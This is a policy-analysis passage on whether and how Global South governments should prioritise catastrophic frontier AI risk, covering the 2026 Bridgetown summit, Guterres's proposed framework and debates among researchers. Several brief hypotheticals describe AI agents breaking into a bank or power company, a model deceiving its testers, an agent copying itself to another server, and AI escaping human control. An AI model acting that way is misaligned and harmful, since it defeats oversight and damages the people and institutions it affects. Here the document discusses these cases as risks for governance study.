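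| Human control | A principle of the text | An appeal by participants, which Mottley announced |
| Testing before release | Mandatory for companies | "Common approaches to testing" in a proposed framework |
| Serious incidents | Shared reporting | Openness about incidents and near misses |
| International body | A possible institution to verify compliance and call states together | A framework with independent oversight |
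| Access | Expertise and trusted evaluation for every region | Investment in AI capacity, and shared computing power |
| What companies should do | Test their models and let evaluators in | Invest |

The items in the right-hand column come from several sources. The summit's own text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants called for human control, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, made the proposals on testing, incidents and oversight. Reporters may have left out other parts of the Call to Action, but both of Xinhua's versions give investment as its demand.

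The summit kept human control, shared learning from incidents and independent evaluation. Speakers added near misses, which the Nordic text does not mention. The Call to Action also expanded the request for access. In September, access was the last part of the second of three demands, and it meant "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation", the means of checking an AI model. By November, it was the main demand and covered the means of building and using a model.

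Between September and November, the demand that companies test before release dropped out of the message. Nobody at Bridgetown is on record repeating it, though Guterres came close. The message also no longer included the proposed institution with power to convene governments when a model crosses a danger threshold. Companies went from having to submit to evaluation to being potential donors.

The Call to Action's main demand, taken alone, fails the test because it gives no cause or scale and proposes a different remedy. The summit as a whole does better on cause and remedy but poorly on scale, though Norway and Finland had already weakened the claim about scale by writing only of "serious risks". The senders apparently didn't feel misread. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Nordic call. Her own ministry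 described the main message as "human-centric" and well-governed development, with the benefits shared more evenly.

### Mottley's off switch

The best example of localisation at Bridgetown came in a public conversation between Mottley and Guterres. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a republished UN News report, Mottley took two questions about frontier labs. One was whether a lab should be liable when its AI agent breaks into a Barbadian bank, and the other was whether Barbados needs a "kill switch" for shutting out that lab's models during an emergency. She answered yes to both and said the power to cut off access must be a condition of the sale.

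A Barbadian voter can picture software robbing a bank, and the example keeps the claim that an AI agent might do serious damage nobody ordered. Liability also makes the developer pay for the damage, which gives it a reason to test. The damage is smaller than in the original warning, though losing a bank could be a national emergency on an island with few of them.

The remedy is limited. A contract can end a government's own use of a model, but residents would still have access to it over the internet, and no one can recall an open-weight model from computers that already have it. A developer might also give up the Barbadian market rather than accept the condition. Caribbean governments buying together would have a better chance of getting a developer to accept it.

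Some of Mottley's citizens were ready to listen. In *Do they really think Skynet is coming?* (Barbados Today, 2026), the columnist Robert Chase answered the title's question with "Maybe". He wrote that he pays attention when the people building powerful AI say it needs safeguards, so a company's warning can carry weight with a foreign reader. He then added that his own thoughts were "closer to home".

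### Guterres's framework

Guterres used the summit to propose a multilateral AI risk management framework. He wanted governments to develop it within a year, a target that also made the headline of The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), an AFP story in a Pakistani newspaper. He listed six parts:

- shared safety measures;
- common approaches to testing;
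- clear safeguards and standards;
- basic requirements for transparency;
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models;
- support so that every country can put the rest into practice.

The fifth item keeps much of the norm's remedy, but the framework would not be binding, so developers could still refuse. Guterres also wants a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building and better ways to test whether AI works safely in local conditions. The UN's scientific panel supported better testing in a brief the day before the summit, pointing out that models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. Such testing is useful, but it would not necessarily show a ministry whether a model helps people make weapons.

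Gill's figures on incident response teams, which contain cyberattacks and restore systems, help make the case for the proposal. He gives 500 teams for high-income countries and six for low-income ones. The World Bank classed 87 economies as high-income and 25 as low-income in the year to June 2026, so there are nearly six teams for each rich country and about one for every four poor ones.

The gap matters for the norm because an AI agent that breaks into a power company does more damage where nobody is on call to stop it. But the figures leave out middle-income countries, and a count of teams does not show how good they are. Response teams also deal with attacks after they happen, so having more of them would not tell a government whether a model was safe to release.

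### Is this how support is won?

A diplomat could defend all of this as ordinary bargaining. Governments seldom join an agreement that gives them nothing, as China and India showed in the ozone negotiations, and a weak first step such as the Vienna Convention can lead to binding commitments. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue had never taken part in a discussion on AI. If money brings them back, they will hear the warning more than once, and some of their delegates may come to believe it.

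The comparison with ozone breaks down because the funding has a different purpose. The Multilateral Fund paid countries to keep a promise about particular chemicals. The Bridgetown Call to Action requests investment, and nothing in the reports of it ties the money to a promise about frontier models. A government could accept the chips without ever asking a developer for a test result. Donors may prefer this, since a company that pays for a country's computing centre is less likely to face hard questions from that country's government.

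Guterres's list is closer to a real exchange because it puts support for poorer countries beside independent evaluation. Donors could tighten the link by reserving some of a regional GPU pool's hours for testing open-weight models, paying the testers' salaries, and asking members to share reports of serious incidents in return. In a video message to the summit, French President Emmanuel Macron suggested the harsher alternative of making market access conditional on agreement to the Paris Call's principles. This would work on companies that want to sell in Europe, but few middle-income countries have a market large enough to do the same.

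Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to defend the framework. The Group of 77, which represents well over a hundred governments, supports the sixth item. The states that signed the Nordic and Paris calls, most of them rich, support the fifth, which is easier to trade away.

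## Should these governments make catastrophic AI risk a priority?

The five-step scale gives the same score to a government that has never heard of catastrophic AI risk and one that studied the warning and decided not to make it a priority. That decision can be a reasoned one. A ministry with only a few AI specialists has to decide whether they should study foreign models that might one day help someone make a weapon, or the welfare software that is wrongly cutting off pensioners' benefits now. Most people who have argued carefully about this choice accept that the danger is possible, but they disagree about how much a government without frontier labs can do and which harms should come first.

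### The case for concern

Cecil Abungu, who coordinates the ILINA Program in Nairobi, helped write two of the fullest arguments for concern. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, write about systems that match or beat people at economically valuable work. They argue in four steps:

1. These systems will spread to almost every country, as mobile phones and the internet did.
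2. Poorer countries will suffer more, because many have weak institutions, recurring wars and economies that depend on cheap labour.
3. Their governments can do little by controlling how people use AI at home. Users can reach a foreign model through a virtual private network (VPN), the computers running it may be abroad, and few regulators have the staff to investigate.
4. Governments should therefore try to influence how companies develop the technology, through expert study groups and coalitions that press the companies and Western states.

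They expect six harms: lost export jobs, deadlier wars, longer-lasting dictatorships, manipulation, the decline of local cultures, and mass death from AI that pursues the wrong goals. The norm on frontier AI covers mass death, but it covers war only where bioweapons or cyberattacks are involved. The other harms could be severe, but a government could take them seriously without worrying about catastrophe.

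A country's vulnerability gives it more reason to fear some catastrophes than others. An engineered epidemic would probably kill more people in a country with few hospital beds. Human extinction would kill everyone, in Kenya as in Sweden, so weak institutions give Kenya no special reason to fear it.

The third step holds for catastrophic misuse, since one person with a VPN might cause a disaster. It is much weaker for everyday harm, because a regulator can find a bank or a welfare office and order it to change its software. Abungu and his co-authors knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI, but in July 2024 Brazil's data-protection authority had ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts.

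### Four claimed means of influence

Step four depends on these governments having some influence over AI development. Abungu, Malonza and Adan had already argued in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023) that some of them do, using India and Singapore as their main examples. Singapore isn't a middle-income state, so for this group the argument rests largely on India.

Developers train frontier models in large data centres, and the host country can set conditions for using them. By 2023 India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme, one of which ranked 75th in the world, and Amazon and Microsoft had each announced more than a gigawatt of data centre capacity there. Abungu, Malonza and Adan suggest that hosts require reports on large training runs, inspect sites at random and fine companies heavily for failing to report. They concede that American regulation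 would remain the main control and that companies had tended to train models near home. A developer that dislikes India's conditions can also train elsewhere, unless sites are scarce or other hosts set the same conditions.

**Supplying labour.** Developers pay people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to give the kind they prefer. Some of this work is done in Kenya, where one contractor reportedly paid data labellers $13 to $16 a day. The three authors argue that higher minimum wages and taxes on the industry would make advanced AI more expensive to build. But developers also use this feedback to teach models to refuse harmful requests, so taxing it would make safety training more expensive too. Companies could hire elsewhere or use feedback from other AI models, and the authors admit that the richest might pay the extra cost. Higher wages would help the workers but are a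 poor way to prevent a catastrophe.

People can remove an open-weight model's safeguards by training it further, which is called fine-tuning. One technique cut the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 gigabytes to 48, which fits on a single high-end chip. One proposal is for governments to require risk assessments from developers who adapt the most advanced models. A government clearly has authority over developers who live in its country, but officials can't easily find out who is fine-tuning a model on a single chip. The rule would work better on companies that want to sell what they make than on people with bad intentions.

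**Shaping international rules.** Developing countries have changed global agreements before. In 2001 an African-led group won a declaration from the World Trade Organization confirming that governments could license cheap copies of patented medicines. India and others secured lighter duties for poorer countries in the 2015 Paris climate agreement. In both cases, developing countries won more freedom for themselves. Establishing a norm on frontier AI is harder because they would have to help impose limits on the United States, China and their companies.

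Abungu, Malonza and Adan also warn that this influence could work against safety. If governments come to see highly capable AI as essential to their development, they may support looser international rules and relax their own. In Geneva, the Group of 77 called AI a development issue first, which suggests that many governments already lean that way. Abungu, Malonza and Adan call catastrophe one of several important concerns and never ask governments to put it above everything else.

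### Orembo on the harms that tests miss

Liz Orembo, a researcher at Research ICT Africa, sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy. She calls the warnings about frontier AI legitimate but disagrees with making catastrophic AI risk a priority.

Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceive its testers or help with a biological attack. Deployment risks arise when an institution puts a system to use, and even a model that passes every frontier test can pose them. A credit-scoring program may shut informal workers out of loans, or a medical translator may fail in a language that nobody tested. The UN's scientific panel found that machines had mistranslated "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

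She adds that common safety measures depend on other institutions working. A company's transparency report does some good where journalists read it, a data-protection authority can act on it and victims can sue, but it may change nothing where these are missing. She therefore wants African institutions to produce their own evidence, preferably through a regional safety institute under the African Union, since 54 countries can't each build one.

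Her argument about what the tests leave out is convincing, but it does not show that model risks are smaller than deployment risks, and she estimates neither. She calls some deployment risks existential because of their "slow violence", while Abungu uses the word to mean human extinction. Her point about weak institutions also supports his case, since a country whose courts and emergency services struggle with a faulty welfare program would struggle more with an attack on its power grid.

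### Rights and development first

The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance object to more than the choice of tests. The Forum describes itself as a coalition of 45 civil-society organisations, and the Alliance is a network of 26 (CADE, *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*, 2026). They issued a joint statement on 3 July, just before the Geneva dialogue, and the African digital-rights organisation CIPESA (2026) published the full text.

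They write that a few American and Chinese companies control over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, while people in the South supply cheap labour, minerals, land and water and have no say in the result. They conclude that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy". They want publicly owned computing power, fairer rules on data, greater duties for the countries that have gained most from the technology, and a treaty that holds multinational companies liable for abuses.

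The coalitions do not mention loss of control or AI's potential to help with weapons of mass destruction. But they ask for a global moratorium on the sale and use of some systems, including spyware, social scoring and AI-driven autonomous weapons, and they want AI developers to follow the precautionary principle. Applied consistently, that principle would also require a company to hold back a frontier model it can't show is safe. The coalitions could therefore accept the safety norm's requirement to hold back such models without giving up any of their own demands.

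The deeper disagreement is over who owns frontier models. Even if every model were proved harmless, the coalitions would still object to the same companies owning them, whereas someone who mainly fears extinction could be content. Meeting the coalitions' demand for public computing power might also increase the number of organisations able to build powerful models, which many safety advocates would regard as a new danger.

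### Leicht on what outsiders can change

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, takes advanced AI as seriously as Abungu does, but he thinks safety advocates give governments without frontier labs the wrong job. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, makes three main claims:

- **Outside pressure doesn't work.** He points to the delays to the EU's AI Act and expects Washington to step in if the law ever becomes a real burden on American companies. The UN can't force a major power to do anything.
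- **Trying does damage.** It lets American opponents present safety as a foreign project. It also asks governments to spend their limited bargaining power on a global good instead of their own interests.
- **The effort has a cost.** Advocates have little money and few skilled people, and they lose credibility on other questions.

He wants advocates to help governments prepare for AI that others build, by defending against misuse, protecting workers' incomes and keeping international relations stable. A government that can't regulate a foreign model still has good reason to protect its hospitals and power stations from it.

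The first claim is strongest for small markets. If the EU finds it hard to constrain OpenAI, Kenya will find it harder. But he wrote before the EU could enforce its model rules, and what the EU does with that power will be a much better test than the delays.

Leicht's advice on what to do suits rich countries. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), an interview recorded in June, he suggests that states make themselves indispensable to the American AI industry through chipmaking machines, memory chips or advanced factories. Few middle-income states control a comparable bottleneck. As a last resort, he considers a joint frontier model built by Europe, Canada, Japan and similar allies for about $500 billion. Anthonio Oladimeji, who works in Nigeria, objected in an online comment that Leicht has in mind countries with functioning institutions and real technical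 capacity.

Others think that states outside the two leading powers can do more. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that the United States and China can't verify each other's claims about AI, which gives technically capable third countries a role in certification and audits. India might qualify, but most middle-income states would first need technical experts. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* makes the more modest claim that such countries can't enforce a pause in AI development but can draft standards and bring rivals together.

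Leicht directly contradicts Abungu's group on policy. He says governments can't influence how companies develop AI, and the group says governments can't do much about how people use it. Both could be largely right about small states. If so, the most useful work left is limiting the damage, for example by repairing vulnerable software, watching for unusual disease outbreaks and keeping paper records in hospitals. This would help against many kinds of misuse but do little against AI that had escaped human control on a large scale.

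### Can one institution handle both?

Orembo's regional institute could share staff and equipment with a frontier testing unit. The Global South Alliance's *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) calls for regional testing centres, independent audits and failure rates broken down by language and gender. A laboratory set up for that work could also cheaply check a model's safeguards in local languages, as the testing network did in Kiswahili. But testing whether a model helps someone make a pathogen requires biologists and strict security.

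Schwab and colleagues point out that an incident-reporting duty applies only to the events it was written to cover. A bank that must report fraud, for instance, may have no duty to report an AI agent that copied itself to another server without stealing anything. Reusing an existing reporting channel saves money only if officials also add the new kind of event to the list of reportable events.

In a related reply, Wiaterek and colleagues argue that safety makes adoption last. They cite M-PESA, Kenya's mobile-money service, which people adopted quickly because they trusted its security and the institutions behind it. They also cite the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never operated, as a warning against ignoring local risks. Sumaya Nur Adan co-wrote both this article and the 2023 paper on bystanders, so the article partly reframes a concern she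 already held.

M-PESA is good evidence that ordinary reliability wins customers, because users could see whether their money arrived. They can't see whether a chatbot would help a stranger make a weapon, so testing for that may not win any. The article also says that public trust in AI is already high in these countries, which weakens the claim that safety rules would speed adoption. Abungu and his co-authors treat the same trust as a danger, since trusting users are easier to manipulate.

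Safety and development conflict in some cases. A company may withhold a product from a small market that demands expensive tests, and a specialist who studies bioweapons can't work on tax reform at the same time. Defending a bank against AI-assisted hackers conflicts much less with development, because a finance ministry would want that defence anyway.

### Which disagreements are about facts?

| Question | Kind | What would help to settle it |
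|---|---|---|
| How likely is an AI catastrophe? | Fact | Better tests and records of near misses, though experts may still disagree |
| Can foreign governments change what frontier developers do? | Fact | The EU's enforcement of its model rules |
| Can a government control AI use at home? | Fact | Comparing countries before and after they restrict a service |
| Do safety rules slow adoption? | Fact | Comparing similar countries with and without them |
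| Should a smaller, certain harm today come before a larger, uncertain one? | Value | Public argument and elections |
| How much does a government owe foreigners and future generations? | Value | The same |
| Who may decide what counts as safety? | Value | Negotiation |

An invented example shows how facts and values combine. Suppose a country of 50 million people faces a 1% chance, over ten years, of an AI-assisted epidemic that would kill 1% of its population. That is 500,000 deaths if it happens, or 5,000 expected deaths. The government can pay for one of two programmes:

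1. Diplomacy, which lowers the chance of the epidemic by a thousandth, from 1% to 0.999%. This saves 5 expected lives at home.
2. Better hospitals and disease monitoring, which cut the country's death toll by a tenth. This saves 500.

A government that counts only its own citizens should choose the hospitals. But if the epidemic would also kill 1% of people everywhere, the same diplomacy would save about 820 expected lives among the world's 8.2 billion people, so a government that faces the same facts but counts everyone equally should choose diplomacy.

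Most finance ministers give priority to their own citizens' interests, as voters expect. A country like Kenya or Peru can therefore reasonably put disease monitoring and cyber defence ahead of trying to regulate frontier developers, while supporting a regional testing body and asking larger powers for their test results. Neither government has much excuse for ignoring catastrophic AI risk, since disease monitoring and cyber defence also help against ordinary epidemics and crime.

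The case for going further is stronger in India because it hosts large data centres, has developers who can adapt advanced models, and has influence in international negotiations. A government that still declines could publish its reasons, including which claim it rejects. For example, if it rejects the claim that outsiders can influence developers, a later minister would know to reconsider once the EU has tried to enforce its rules against a developer.
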